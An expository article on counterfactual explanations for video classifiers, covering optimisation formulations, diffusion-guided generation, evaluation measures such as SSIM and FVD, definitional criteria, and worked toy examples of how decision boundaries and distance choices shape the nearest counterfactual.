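# Counterfactual explanations for video classifiers

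## Video classifiers and counterfactual explanations

A video classifier is a model that takes a fixed number of frames in order and returns a score for each of several classes, such as actions or emotions. A counterfactual explanation of one of its decisions is a second video, close to the original, that the same classifier labels differently, so that a person can compare the two and see what the decision depended on. *Back to the Feature* (Wang, Che and colleagues, 2025) gives an example, using a classifier that Wang and colleagues trained on short recordings of faces showing eight emotions. The classifier labelled one clip "angry" with 98% confidence, but that score does not explain why it chose "angry" rather than "sad". To explain the choice, Wang and colleagues generated another clip of the same person, with somewhat different facial movements, which the classifier labels "sad". It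 labels a third clip, with other facial movements, "happy".

The model being examined is called the target classifier, the alternative label ("sad") is the target class, and the altered clip is the counterfactual video. Most work on visual counterfactuals concerns single images, and many components of the few video methods come from this work.

### What the classifier receives

A video classifier receives a clip as an array of numbers with four dimensions: time, height, width and colour. *LD-ViCE* (Varshney, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), which presents another method for generating counterfactual videos, gives the array's size as F × H × W × C. The clip has F frames of H by W pixels, and each pixel has C colour values, normally three (red, green and blue).

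The classifier uses only some of the clip's frames. In the "angry" case, the video has 33 frames at eight per second, or about four seconds, and the classifier takes every second frame until it has 16. At 512 by 512 pixels, those 16 frames contain about 12.6 million numbers, from which the classifier computes eight scores. The sampled frames are a quarter of a second apart, so an eyebrow twitch that falls entirely between two of them cannot affect the label, even if it is obvious to a person watching. Varshney and colleagues also use 16 frames, but at eight per second, so their classifiers receive about two seconds of video.

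The last step is usually a softmax, which turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one. "98% confidence" means that the number for "angry" was 0.98, not that 98 out of 100 such clips show an angry person. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the two highest scores are tied and the classifier's top label changes. A counterfactual video lies on the other side of that boundary from the original, ideally just past it.

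Classifiers differ in how they bring the frames together, and this matters here because it limits which changes to a video could alter the label at all. The simplest way is to run an image classifier $g$ on each frame $x_t$ and average the scores:

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{F}\sum_{t=1}^{F} g(x_t)$$

If a classifier sums per-frame outputs, reversing the clip or shuffling its frames does not change the label, because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. Such a classifier can respond to static features, which are visible in a single frame (such as a pose or a background), but not to temporal features, which need at least two frames in order (such as the direction of motion).

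Convolution over space and time can detect changes between frames. A convolution slides a small block of learned weights across the input and computes a weighted sum of the values under the block at each position. For an image, the block spans a few pixels in each direction; for a video, it also spans a few consecutive frames. A block with negative weights on its first frame and matching positive weights on its last gives zero where nothing changes and a large value where a bright edge has just arrived. Further layers apply the same operation to the results, so they draw on longer stretches of the clip. One of the models that Varshney and colleagues set out to explain, a 3D ResNet for heart ultrasound, works this way, although it outputs a single number (the share of blood that the left ventricle pumps out with each beat) rather than a class.

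The third way is attention over space and time. The model cuts the clip into small blocks and represents each one as a list of numbers, which it updates with a weighted average over other blocks. It computes the weights from the blocks' contents, so a block showing the corner of a mouth in the first second can draw directly on one showing the same corner in the third. Attention alone ignores order, so these models add a code for each block's position in the frame and in time. Wang and colleagues built all three of their target classifiers on one such design, the Video Swin Transformer, which restricts each round of averaging to nearby blocks. VideoMAE, which Varshney and colleagues explain on a dataset of 174 human actions, also uses attention.

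A video classifier that uses convolution or attention can take the order of frames into account, but depending on its training, it may still rely mostly on what single frames look like.

### The nearest input with a different label

The usual formula for a counterfactual explanation comes from work on decisions about people. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, start from a loan: a bank refuses an applicant who earns £30,000, and the explanation is that with £45,000 the applicant would have got the loan. To find such a statement for a trained model, they solve

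$$\arg\min_{x'}\,\max_{\lambda}\;\; \lambda\,\bigl(f_w(x') - y'\bigr)^2 + d(x, x')$$

Here $x$ is the original input, $x'$ the candidate counterfactual, $f_w$ the model with weights $w$, and $y'$ the desired output. Training adjusts $w$ to fit the data, while this search keeps $w$ fixed and changes the input. The first term is zero when the model's output for $x'$ equals $y'$ and grows with the square of the difference between them. The second term, $d(x, x')$, measures the distance between the candidate and the original.

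The number $\lambda$ multiplies the label term, so it sets how much a miss on the label counts relative to distance. Maximising over $\lambda$ makes the whole expression arbitrarily large for any candidate whose output misses $y'$, so the solution is the nearest candidate that reaches $y'$. In practice, Wachter and colleagues solve for $x'$ with some value of $\lambda$, raise it, and repeat until the output is close enough. Methods for classifiers with many classes generally replace the squared miss with the cross-entropy, which for a single target class is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives it. If "sad" has a probability of 1%, the cross-entropy is about 4.6, and at 90% it is about 0.1.

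The explanation depends heavily on the choice of $d$, as an experiment by Wachter and colleagues shows. They trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score, then searched for inputs that would bring a student's prediction to the average. One student had a grade average of 3.1 and an exam score of 39. With plain squared distance and race unchanged, the counterfactual was a grade average of 1.5 and an exam score of 38.4. When they scaled each variable by its spread in the data, the counterfactual became 3.0 and 34.0. The first explanation is nearly all about grades, while the second is nearly all about the exam. Grade averages cover a much smaller range than exam scores, so even a large change in grade average adds little to the unscaled distance, and another student's counterfactual had a grade average of −1.6. Wachter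 and colleagues recommend, as a first choice, the sum of absolute differences with each variable divided by its median absolute deviation, because this tends to change only a few variables.

Pixels make the choice harder because a single pixel doesn't have a meaning the way an income does. Shifting a finely textured picture one pixel to the left changes a great many pixel values, but a person would barely notice the difference.

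### Saliency maps

The saliency map, a more familiar kind of visual explanation, is a heatmap laid over the input. The simplest version takes the derivative of a class score with respect to each pixel, which is the rate at which the score would change if that pixel changed slightly, and colours each pixel by the size of its derivative. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) distinguishes heatmap methods, which assign every input feature a number for its contribution to the decision, from counterfactual methods, which construct a minimally changed input that would change that decision.

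For the "angry" clip, a map might highlight the brows and the mouth. That would show where the evidence lies, but not whether the brows need to rise, drop or keep still for the label to become "sad", or whether they need to make the same movement half a second later. Varshney and colleagues point out that a map can likewise highlight an object without indicating whether adding, removing, resizing or recolouring it would change the outcome. The counterfactual video shows one particular change that alters the outcome.

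*MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) draws a stronger contrast, claiming that saliency maps only highlight correlated regions, whereas counterfactuals uncover causal factors behind a decision. This seems to understate a little what saliency maps show, because a derivative of the classifier's score describes how the classifier responds to its input, whatever correlations there were in the training data. The difference is perhaps better described as the size of the change considered. The derivative describes very small changes around the original input, and a map that shows only its size omits their direction. A counterfactual is a change big enough to alter the label, which can be checked by running the classifier on the result. The two approaches also overlap, since most current methods for making counterfactual images use these same derivatives at every step.

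### Steering a diffusion model

For images, searching only for the nearest input with a different label tends to find adversarial examples, which are inputs altered in ways that mean nothing to a person but change the classifier's label. Wachter and colleagues recognized this and concluded that it matters at least as much for a counterfactual to come from a possible world as to be near the original input. The common remedy is to make the changes with an image generator, which has learned what real pictures look like. Recent work mostly uses diffusion models for this.

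A diffusion model learns to undo damage. During training, a program takes a clean image $x$ and mixes in random noise $\epsilon$:

$$z_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

$\bar\alpha_t$ shrinks as the step $t$ increases, so $z_t$ is a slightly grainy picture at early steps and almost all noise at the last step. A neural network learns to predict the noise from $z_t$ and $t$. To generate a new image, one starts from pure noise, uses the network to predict the noise in it, and removes a little. This is repeated, often for hundreds of steps, with rough shapes forming before fine texture.

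Without guidance, the process produces an arbitrary plausible picture. Classifier guidance steers it towards a chosen class. At each step, the target classifier scores the current picture, and the gradient of the target class's log-probability with respect to the pixels gives the direction in which that probability rises fastest. The program shifts the next denoising step slightly in that direction. However, an ordinary classifier is trained only on clean images and may score noisy ones poorly. Many methods therefore subtract all the predicted noise at once and have the classifier score the resulting rough estimate of the finished picture.

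To serve as an explanation, the result must also resemble the original. *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues, 2022) used two techniques for this that have become standard. It guided the image towards the original as well as towards the target class, and it started from the original with noise added up to the halfway point, 100 steps out of 200, instead of from pure noise. At that stage, a horse in a field is still roughly a horse-shaped patch on a green background, and guidance towards "zebra" can add stripes without moving it. The diffusion model had no information about classes, so whatever made the result more zebra-like had to come from the classifiers guiding it.

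MaskDiME is a current version of the recipe. To turn an unsmiling face into a smiling one, Guo and colleagues add noise up to step 60 of 200 and then denoise under guidance from a loss with three parts: a classification term for "smiling", a perceptual term that compares neural-network features of the new and old faces, and a small penalty on pixel differences. This is Wachter and colleagues' formula with a two-part distance, and Guo and colleagues try the weights 8, 10 and 15 on the classification term until the label flips, much as Wachter and colleagues raised $\lambda$. Guo and colleagues also add a mask. At every step, they select the 5% of pixels with the largest classifier gradients and widen that region slightly. Only pixels in the region follow the guided path, and the rest return to the original image with the matching amount of noise. As a result, the edits are concentrated around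 the mouth, whereas earlier methods also altered hair and background.

Choosing how much noise to add is a trade-off, because too little keeps the image from changing enough and too much makes it look less like a real photograph of a face. *FiRe* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured this with a newer method that refines the image at a single, fixed noise level. At a level of 0.2, on a scale where 0 is the clean image and 1 is pure noise, only 87.3% of the face images flipped between smiling and not smiling. At 0.4, 99.9% did. Raising the level to 0.8 left the flip rate at 99.9% but increased FID, a measure of realism for which lower is better, from 1.98 to 12.6. The trade-off is worse for video, since a half-noised clip keeps its coarse motion as well as its layout.

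Many diffusion models work on a latent, a compressed numerical form of the image or video, because denoising millions of pixel values is slow. A decoder turns the latent back into pixels, which the classifier then scores. The methods of Wang and colleagues and of Varshney and colleagues both do this with a video diffusion model, which denoises all the frames of a clip together.

### Measures

Experiments on counterfactual videos mostly report the same five numbers, which Wang and colleagues compute as follows.

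- Flip rate: the share of counterfactual videos that the target classifier assigns to the target class.
- SSIM (structural similarity): compares the brightness, contrast and structure of each original frame with those of the counterfactual frame at the same moment, and averages over the clip; 1 means identical.
- LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity): compares the same pairs of frames through the features that a trained image network computes from them; lower means more alike.
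- FID (Fréchet inception distance): summarises the network features of all original frames, and of all generated frames, by their mean and covariance, and measures the distance between the two summaries; lower means more realistic.
- FVD (Fréchet video distance): the same calculation with features from a network that takes in whole clips, so that movement affects the result, whereas shuffling the frames of a video leaves its FID unchanged.

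## What counts as a counterfactual for a video

Flip rate, SSIM and the other measures give scores to a counterfactual video, but a definition has to come first. Varshney and colleagues offer one. For a classifier $f$ and an original video $x$ with prediction $y = f(x)$, they look for a video $x'$ of the same dimensions with $f(x') = y'$, where $y'$ differs from $y$. Among all the plausible videos that meet this condition, $x'$ should contain the smallest set of changes that alters the decision, and it should stay coherent over time. Only the condition on the label appears in their paper as an equation. If $d$ stands for the size of the change and $\mathcal{P}$ for the set of plausible, coherent videos, the whole definition fits on one line:

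$$x' = \arg\min_{v \in \mathcal{P}} d(x, v) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(v) = y', \quad y' \neq y$$

This is close to Wachter and colleagues' formula, with the search restricted to $\mathcal{P}$. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* defines counterfactuals for images with the same parts, except for the condition on time. Video needs that condition because each frame can look realistic on its own even when the clip is impossible, as when a cup is on a table in one frame and on the floor in the next.

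### Any other label, or one in particular

The label $y'$ can be left open or named in advance. Yu and Ha (2026), in *From Explanations to Interventions*, give these cases separate success conditions, which in the notation used here are $f(x') \neq f(x)$ for an open label and $f(x') = y'$ for a named one. Their models predict the next link in a timestamped record of events, such as which item of an online course a student will turn to, and a counterfactual is an edit to the earlier events.

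With two classes, requiring any other label is the same as requiring a specific one. With eight emotions, an "angry" clip has seven specific counterfactuals, one for each other emotion, and the nearest of these is the answer when any other label will do. It shows the smallest change that makes the classifier drop "angry", but if its label is "disgust", it doesn't explain why the classifier didn't choose "sad".

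Wang et al. and Varshney et al. both specify a target class. A clip meant to become "sad" that is classified as "fear" counts against the flip rate, even though its label changed. Varshney et al. choose the target at random from the classes the classifier did not predict. This is reasonable for testing a method, but with 174 actions, most of the resulting comparisons are probably ones no user would have wondered about. Yu and Ha use the options their model ranked second, fifth and tenth, which lets them control how far the target is from being the model's top choice.

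Yu and Ha also claim only that their program returns the smallest successful edit, meaning the one with the fewest changes, among the candidates it tried. The same caution applies to video because no search can cover all of $\mathcal{P}$. A counterfactual video shows that a change of that size is enough to alter the classifier's output, but a smaller change might also work.

When the model outputs a number, requiring only a different output is too weak a condition. An ejection fraction of 54.9% differs from one of 55%, so almost any alteration of a heart ultrasound would qualify. Varshney and colleagues therefore set target numbers. If the model predicts 50% or more, which is the clinical range for normal function, the target is 35%; if it predicts less, the target is 60%. On 1,288 validation clips, their counterfactuals missed the target by 0.29 percentage points on average. But the target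 also determines how large the change must be. A prediction of 51% must fall by 16 points, although a fall of just over one point would take it below the normal range. Someone asking why the model rated this heart as normal would probably learn more from a target just under 50%.

### Five criteria

Wang and colleagues break the definition into five criteria: validity, proximity, actionability, realism and spatiotemporal consistency. These are hard to apply in some cases.

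**Validity** means that the target classifier gives $x'$ the target class, whether or not a person would agree. When Wang and colleagues generated counterfactuals for the class "kicking", the videos showed someone stepping backwards and nobody kicking. In many of the training clips for that class, one person kicks while another backs away, and the classifier had apparently learned to recognise the backing away. A stricter criterion that also required the videos to look like kicking to a person would have excluded them, along with the evidence of what the classifier had learned.

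Much stranger changes also count as valid. Suppose that replacing one frame of a 33-frame video with a white one, like a photographer's flash, changes the classifier's prediction from "angry" to "sad". By the usual measures, this edit is very small. The other 32 frames are unchanged, so the average SSIM is about 0.97, compared with 0.81 for Wang and colleagues' emotion counterfactuals.

**Proximity**, in their wording, means that the edit is minimal and localized, affects only designated factors such as the action, and preserves the scene's identity and layout. It limits what changes as well as how much. Pixel distances are sensitive to tiny shifts, and they also pick up fine detail that a decoder fills in and that is irrelevant to the explanation, as Farid, Schrodi and colleagues noted in *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2023). Wang and colleagues show why proximity is needed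 in addition to validity. They turned a "salute" clip into "cheer" in two ways. With their full method, the actor raises both arms on the spot. Without the stage that first brings the generated video close to the original, the actor steps to the right and then raises both arms. The classifier gave both videos a confidence of 0.98, so its score does not show that the step was unnecessary.

If a clip of someone waving is edited to delay the wave by half a second (four frames at eight frames per second), most people would call the two clips the same. But a frame-by-frame comparison shows differences wherever the arm is moving. The criterion doesn't clearly settle the case either, since the edit is spread over the whole wave but changes only one factor, its start time. It seems right to count the delayed clip as near. If the delay flipped the label, it would usefully show that the classifier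 relies on when the wave happens.

A clip of a different actor making the same wave at the same moment fails the criterion, because the person has changed. If the label also changed, the cause would be the actor's appearance, which anyone checking the classifier for bias would want to know. The criterion allows only "designated" factors to change, so someone has to choose them beforehand, and the explanation can identify only those factors as causes.

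**Actionability** comes from decisions about people, where a refused applicant wants to know what to do next. Wang and colleagues ask for changes that human users could plausibly make, which excludes tweaks to individual pixels. The flash qualifies because anybody can set one off. The change of actor is harder to classify, since nobody can become someone else but a film crew could reshoot the scene in minutes. A patient can't choose to have an ejection fraction of 60%, but a video for which the model predicts that value may still help a cardiologist judge the model. If the aim is to explain a classifier rather than advise the person in the video, actionability may do little except exclude noise, which the realism criterion already excludes.

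**Realism** requires photographic quality and coherent movement like those of natural videos such as the original. **Spatiotemporal consistency** requires that the edits fit together across space and time, with smooth and physically plausible motion. The two requirements overlap, but they differ somewhat when a movement is smooth but impossible. For example, a person might jump and, at the top of the jump, glide gently sideways for a second before landing, with every frame sharp and no jerky motion. This clip fails the consistency requirement because the motion is physically implausible, but none of the five standard measures tests for physical plausibility, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that FID and FVD do not account for causal validity. In practice, they rely on a generator trained on real videos being unlikely to produce such motion.

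The flash is the reverse case, possible but abrupt. Requiring smoothness in brightness as well as in paths of movement would rule it out. That seems too strict, because real recordings contain flashes and a classifier that one flash can fool has a real weakness.

Plausibility also depends on the data. Wang and colleagues made a synthetic dataset, Shape-Moving, in which a single object moves up, down, left or right across the picture and the direction is the class, so no single frame reveals the label. An object rising with nothing to lift it is plausible in this dataset but would not be in a video of a kitchen.

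### Conflicts between the criteria

In Varshney and colleagues' experiments, improving proximity reduced validity. Their optional refinement step reconstructs the clip a second time without guidance from the classifier, then restores the original pixels wherever this reconstruction barely differs from the counterfactual. On a dataset of facial expressions, refinement raised SSIM from 0.83 to 0.95 but lowered the flip rate from 1.00 to 0.79, so about 1,650 of the 7,847 test clips missed their target class. Some of the changes that refinement removed evidently mattered to the classifier. On the heart ultrasounds, SSIM rose from 0.75 to 0.89, while the average error grew from 0.29 to 3.07 percentage points. On the faces, one measure of realism, FVD, improved from 28.1 to 19.8, while the other, FID, worsened from 4.19 to 6.45.

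Wang and colleagues' "cheer" video, which the classifier labels with 0.98 confidence, lies well past the decision boundary. Pushing a counterfactual that far makes the target action easier to recognise, but it also adds visible changes that raise the classifier's confidence and aren't needed to flip the label.

How closely the search should stick to the original video is also a choice. Wang and colleagues report in their supplement how many optimisation steps they spent bringing the generated video close to the original before searching for the target class. They used 40 steps for emotions and none for the moving shapes. For actions they set the number by hand, between 0 and 40, and used fewer steps when the two classes were far apart in meaning, as "salute" and "hugging" are. This is sensible, because staying close to a video of one person saluting would make it hard to reach a hug, which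 takes two people. But it means there is no common standard of closeness across their examples, so the sizes of the changes cannot be compared directly.

### What time adds

Time series, which are sequences of measurements such as a heart trace, help show where each part of the definition comes from. They have order but no scene, objects or photographic appearance, so any difficulty they share with video must come from time. *What-If Explanations Over Time* (Schlegel and Seidl, 2026) surveys the methods for generating counterfactuals for time series.

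One difficulty that videos share with time series is that changing a cause requires matching changes to its later effects. If an edit makes a person raise an arm partway through a video, the following frames must show the arm staying up or coming down. The smallest coherent edit can therefore alter many more frames than the smallest edit of any kind.

An edit to a video can be localized in time as well as within the picture. In Schlegel and Seidl's comparisons, plain optimisation changed more than 70% of the time points, each by a tiny amount, while evolutionary search, which breeds and selects candidate edits, changed as little as 10%. In their example of a car sensor signal, a gradient method can change the class by shifting nearly the entire series slightly downwards, while another method can do so by replacing one oscillation around time point 100. Two edits can be equally far from the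 original in squared distance even if one moves a segment and the other adds fine noise throughout. Schlegel and Seidl think that users may prefer the larger but compact change, though they note that most research has neglected how people understand these explanations.

The half-second delay is also a timing problem. Schlegel and Seidl recommend adding comparisons that allow for small shifts in time, because moving a pattern slightly often doesn't change its meaning.

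The problem of the other actor also arises for single images, as do problems of layout and photographic quality. Only video seems to require that objects persist. The cup that jumps from table to floor violates this requirement, which doesn't apply to a photograph, where nothing moves, or to a heart trace, where there are no objects to follow.

### Reasons found in the original video

An earlier approach explains the classification with a statement instead of generating a second video. In *Multimodal Explanations by Predicting Counterfactuality in Videos* (2018), Kanehira, Takemoto and colleagues use statements of the form "X is A and not B because C and D exist in X", where C and D each pair an attribute with a region of the video. Their system might explain that a clip shows a pole vault and not a long jump because of the attribute "using pole", and draw a box that follows the pole from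 frame to frame. They treat the statement as equivalent to the counterfactual that without C and D, the classifier would have chosen B.

The regions are "tubes". At each moment, a tube occupies one cell of a coarse grid laid over the frame, and from one moment to the next it can stay where it is or move to a neighbouring cell. It can start and end at any time. To choose among tubes and attributes, Kanehira and colleagues freeze the target classifier and train a second model on its intermediate features. For every class $c$ and attribute $s$, this model gives each cell $(i,j)$ at time $t$ a score $m_{c,s}(i,j,t)$ for the two occurring there together. Subtracting the score for B from the score for A gives

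$$\Delta m_s(i,j,t) = m_{A,s}(i,j,t) - m_{B,s}(i,j,t)$$

and the score of a tube $R$ is the sum of these differences along it, which a sigmoid function converts into a number between 0 and 1. The subtraction is what makes the answer specific to B. A cell that supports both classes equally contributes nothing, however important it is for A.

There are far too many tubes to try one by one, but the best one can be built up frame by frame. Let $S_t(i,j)$ be the highest total of any tube that ends in cell $(i,j)$ at time $t$. Then

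$$S_t(i,j) = \Delta m_s(i,j,t) + \max\Bigl(0,\ \max_{|k|,|l| \le 1} S_{t-1}(i+k,\,j+l)\Bigr)$$

A tube either extends the best tube that ended in the same or an adjacent cell one time step earlier, or starts afresh if that tube's score was negative. The largest $S_t(i,j)$ in the clip is the score of the best tube for the attribute. The system repeats this for each attribute and returns the highest-scoring pairs of tube and attribute.

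For training and testing, Kanehira and colleagues had crowd workers label the attributes of videos in two datasets, Olympic Sports (783 videos in 16 classes, with 39 attributes) and UCF101-24 (3,204 videos in 24 classes, with 40 attributes). The workers also drew boxes around the attributes in the test videos. The researchers trained the second model without these boxes, using only each video's attribute labels and the fact that a video in one class does not belong to any other.

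In one test, Kanehira and colleagues blanked out the chosen region and ran the classifier again. The probability of A fell in 89% of cases on Olympic Sports and 88% on UCF101-24, compared with 76% and 68% when they blanked out a baseline region instead. The baseline was the centre of the frame for Olympic Sports and a ready-made box around the action for UCF101-24. They then checked whether B was among the three classes whose probability rose most. When B was one of the three strongest alternatives to A, it was in 62% of cases on Olympic Sports and 64% on UCF101-24, compared with 45% for the baseline on both. The advantage shrank when they included unlikely alternatives, such as bowling for a pole vault, perhaps because no particular region separates such different activities.

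These results support the claim that the regions favour A over B, but they do not establish the counterfactual that the label would become B. The test measures whether B gained more than other classes, which can happen while A stays well ahead. Kanehira and colleagues do not report how often the label became B.

The evidence for the attributes is weaker. Kanehira and colleagues found the crowd workers' box that overlapped most with each chosen region and compared its attribute with the system's. The two attributes matched 13% of the time on Olympic Sports and 14% on UCF101-24. Random attributes with the baseline regions matched 2% of the time, so the system had learned something, but in most explanations the workers had marked a different attribute in that place.

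This form of answer is quick to read, which helps with long videos. It contains no generated footage, so viewers don't have to wonder whether a generator introduced the difference. Its attributes can also describe movement. For example, one output gives the body's vertical upward movement as the reason a clip shows rope climbing and not a salsa spin. However, the answer can include only attributes that are on the list and present in the video. It can't give the absence of a landing in sand as the reason a clip isn't a long jump. It also can't show how far or how fast the body would have to move for the label to change. Varshney and colleagues make the related criticism that the method can mask or retrieve existing regions but cannot create new content.

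### What to hold fixed

Anyone who generates new content must decide what may change in the video. The definition leaves this to $d$ and $\mathcal{P}$, and each choice leads to a different question about the classifier.

| Held fixed | What the counterfactual can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| First frame | Another course of events from the same start | Whether a different room or starting pose would change the label |
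| Identity | Other movements by the same person | Whether someone else making the same movements would get another label |
| Camera | Other movements of people and objects | Whether a pan or zoom alone would change the label |
| Duration | Other events within the same few seconds | Whether a longer or shorter recording would change the label |
| Speed | Other movements at the same pace | Whether the same action done faster or slower would change the label |

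Wang and colleagues hold the first frame fixed. They describe the result as a parallel version of events that begins at the same moment as the original and then diverges. This suits questions about movement, and it largely preserves identity and setting, since both are visible at the start. The method is therefore poorly suited to revealing whether a classifier relies on the room or the person's clothes. Fixing the first frame can also force extra movement. If the original opens with an arm already raised, a counterfactual in which the arm hangs down has to show it being lowered, whether or not that motion affects the classifier's output.

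Whether the search may move the camera affects what a counterfactual can show about a class such as "moving something from left to right", one of the actions in Varshney and colleagues' data. When a camera pans to the left, a cup that nobody touches crosses the picture from left to right. If the search could reach this class by moving the camera, without a hand going near the cup, that would suggest that the classifier responds to movement across the picture, whatever causes it. With the camera fixed, the search has to move the cup, and the resulting video would look the same whether the classifier had learned about hands moving objects or only about things crossing the frame.

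Preprocessing can limit the possible changes in speed before the search for a counterfactual begins. Wang and colleagues converted every recording of faces and actions to 33 frames, dropping frames from long recordings and adding frames to short ones. A two-second wave and an eight-second wave both become clips of about four seconds, and the classifiers never receive the original speed. A counterfactual in which somebody waves more slowly therefore describes how the classifier responds to pace within the converted clip, where the wave may look faster or slower than it really was.

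## Decision boundaries over time and the nearest video across them

Holding the first frame, the camera or the speed fixed changes which video with a different label is nearest. The size of this change depends on the shape of the classifier's decision boundary, and first of all on whether frame order affects that boundary.

### Classifiers that ignore order

A classifier that averages per-frame scores ignores the order of the frames, so it gives the same label to a clip of a door opening and to that clip played backwards, which shows the door closing. Eight different frames can be arranged in 40,320 orders, and if one of the resulting videos lies on the decision boundary, they all do. A counterfactual video therefore has to change the appearance of some frames to change the label from "opening" to "closing".

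Kobayashi, Ding and Tamaki (2025) used this property in *Disentangling Static and Dynamic Information for Reducing Static Bias in Action Recognition*. To make an action classifier rely less on backgrounds and objects, they trained its features to be statistically independent of those of a second network that has no access to temporal information. In one version, the second network applies an image model to each frame and averages the results over time. The main classifier, a TimeSformer, takes eight sampled frames and uses attention across space and time.

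SSIM and LPIPS also compare videos frame by frame and average the results, so shuffling both videos in the same way leaves these measures unchanged. With such a measure and a classifier that averages over frames, the nearest counterfactual for a shuffled clip is the nearest counterfactual for the original, shuffled in the same way. Any smooth movement in the result comes from requiring the video to be coherent, or from a generator trained on real videos. A viewer might reasonably conclude that the new movement changed the label, although the label changed only because of the poses in individual frames.

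### An object in eight frames

A classifier that compares frames has a different kind of boundary, and a small example is enough to work it out exactly. An object moves along a line, and $x_t$ is its position in frame $t$, for $t$ from 1 to 8. The classifier computes

$$S(x) = \sum_{t=1}^{8} (t-4.5)\,x_t$$

and outputs "right" if $S$ is positive and "left" if it is negative. The weights run from −3.5 for the first frame to 3.5 for the last, so the score is high when the object is further to the right late in the clip than it was early on. Divided by 42, $S$ is the slope of the straight line that best fits the eight positions.

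If the object moves one position per frame, from position 1 in frame 1 to position 8 in frame 8, then $S$ is 42. The reversed clip has a score of −42. An averaging classifier would give both clips the same score.

The decision boundary consists of all clips with $S = 0$. For now, let the distance between two clips be the square root of the summed squared changes in position. The shortest route to the boundary changes each frame in proportion to its weight. The squared weights also add up to 42, so

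$$x'_t = t - \frac{42}{42}\,(t-4.5) = 4.5$$

In the nearest clip on the boundary, the object stands still at position 4.5. This clip is $42/\sqrt{42}$, or about 6.48, from the original. The reversed clip lies twice as far away in the same direction, at about 12.96, so the original and its reversal are mirror images across the boundary.

Wang and colleagues keep the first frame of the original, and the same restriction here leaves seven frames to change. The squared weights of those seven frames add up to 29.75. The nearest clip on the boundary depends on the restriction, and with this one it is now 7.70 away. In that clip, the object jumps from 1 to 5.53 and then drifts back to 3.06.

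| What may change | Positions in frames 1 to 8 | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Anything | 4.5 throughout | 6.48 |
| All but the first frame | 1, 5.53, 5.12, 4.71, 4.29, 3.88, 3.47, 3.06 | 7.70 |
| All but the first frame, moving at most one position per frame | 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 9.17 |
| All but the first frame, at constant speed | 1 throughout | 11.83 |
| Only the last frame | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, −4 | 12.00 |

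With the speed limit, the object cannot get ahead of its original path because that path already moves at the limit. All the change therefore falls on the last four frames, and the object turns round. At constant speed $v$, the score is $42v$, which is zero only if the object never moves. If only the last frame can change, its weight is 3.5, so the object must move 12 positions to cancel a score of 42. All five clips lie exactly on the boundary, and a slight further change in the same direction makes the label "left".

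Each of these clips is the correct solution under its own restriction, but a person would learn something different from each. One suggests that the label depends on the object moving at all, and another that it depends on the object not turning back. The jump from 1 to 5.53 is a smaller change than turning round, but it is hardly a possible motion for the original object, which never moves more than one position between frames. With no restrictions, the nearest clip happens to show a possible motion, but the object starts in a different place.

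Requiring believable motion can also hide what the classifier does. A second classifier that only subtracts the object's first position from its last gives the original clip a score of 7. It agrees with the first classifier on every clip in which the object moves at constant speed. If every position can change freely, its nearest counterfactual moves the object to 4.5 in the first and last frames and leaves the six frames between them unchanged, at a distance of 4.95. The object's jumps at either end look unrealistic, but they show that this classifier uses only two frames. If the first frame must stay the same and the speed must be constant, both classifiers have the same counterfactual, in which the object stays at 1.

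Recordings of real movement show a similar conflict between keeping an edit small and keeping the movement physically possible. Zaidi, Bobek and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Transition Graphs*, explained classifiers of six hand movements. They recorded the movements from 34 volunteers wearing a glove that measures 20 joint angles. In one case they tried to turn a recording of the thumb touching each fingertip into one of handling a clothes peg. Gradient-based methods changed the classifier's label with a small edit, but the result fell outside the range of real recordings. Methods that splice in stretches of real movement failed to change the label, and one produced jumps that no finger joint can make.

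Across all 15 pairs of movements, edits that stayed within the range of real data succeeded somewhat less often when the classifier separated the pair more accurately (rank correlation −0.37). With only 15 pairs, a correlation of that size could easily be chance, but it gives no support to the idea that realistic edits can easily cross an accurate classifier's boundaries.

### Measuring a change in movement

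The example above measured changes in the object's position, but a video consists of pixels. Suppose the object is a white square (value 1) of 10 by 10 pixels on a black background (value 0). If it shifts by one pixel, ten pixels turn black and ten turn white, so the squared difference is 20. Each further pixel adds 20 until, at a shift of ten pixels, the old and new squares no longer overlap and the difference is 200. It stays at 200 however much farther the square moves. A search that follows the gradient of this distance therefore has no information about whether the square is 11 pixels away or 100.

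Other edits can change the pixels less than movement does. Deleting the square is a change of 100, which is less than moving it six pixels. Showing it at half brightness in both the old place and a new one is a change of only 50. A search for the smallest change in pixels will therefore tend to fade objects out or leave faint copies of them, unless a generator prevents it.

Optical flow describes movement more directly. For each pixel, it estimates how far and in which direction the content there moves before the next frame. In *Robustness Guarantees for Deep Neural Networks on Videos*, Wu and Kwiatkowska (2019) compute the flow between every two adjacent frames and measure the distance between two videos by the difference between their flow sequences. For a single moving object, the flow is roughly the step it takes between frames, so the original clip has seven steps of one position to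 the right.

The next table compares the example clips with the original in all three ways. The square is ten pixels wide, and its positions are ten pixels apart. The flow column compares only the object's seven steps.

| Clip | Distance in position | Squared pixel difference | Distance in flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stands still at 4.5 | 6.48 | 1,400 | 2.65 |
| Jumps ahead and drifts back | 7.70 | about 1,280 | 4.94 |
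| Turns round halfway | 9.17 | 800 | 3.61 |
| Stands still at 1 | 11.83 | 1,400 | 2.65 |
| Changes only in the last frame | 12.00 | 200 | 12.00 |
| Runs backwards | 12.96 | 1,600 | 5.29 |

The clip that changes only in the last frame is by far the closest to the original in pixels, because the other seven frames match exactly, but the furthest in flow, because the object jumps 11 positions to the left. Flow is the same for an object standing still at 4.5 as for one standing still at 1, because it records movement but not position.

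Flow also leaves out changes that involve no movement. When Wu and Kwiatkowska brightened a frame from a video of a hammer throw, the flow stayed almost the same. They regard this as a strength because brightness doesn't alter the action. It could be a weakness for explanations, though, because if a classifier relied on brightness, a counterfactual could darken the whole clip and still count as almost identical to the original.

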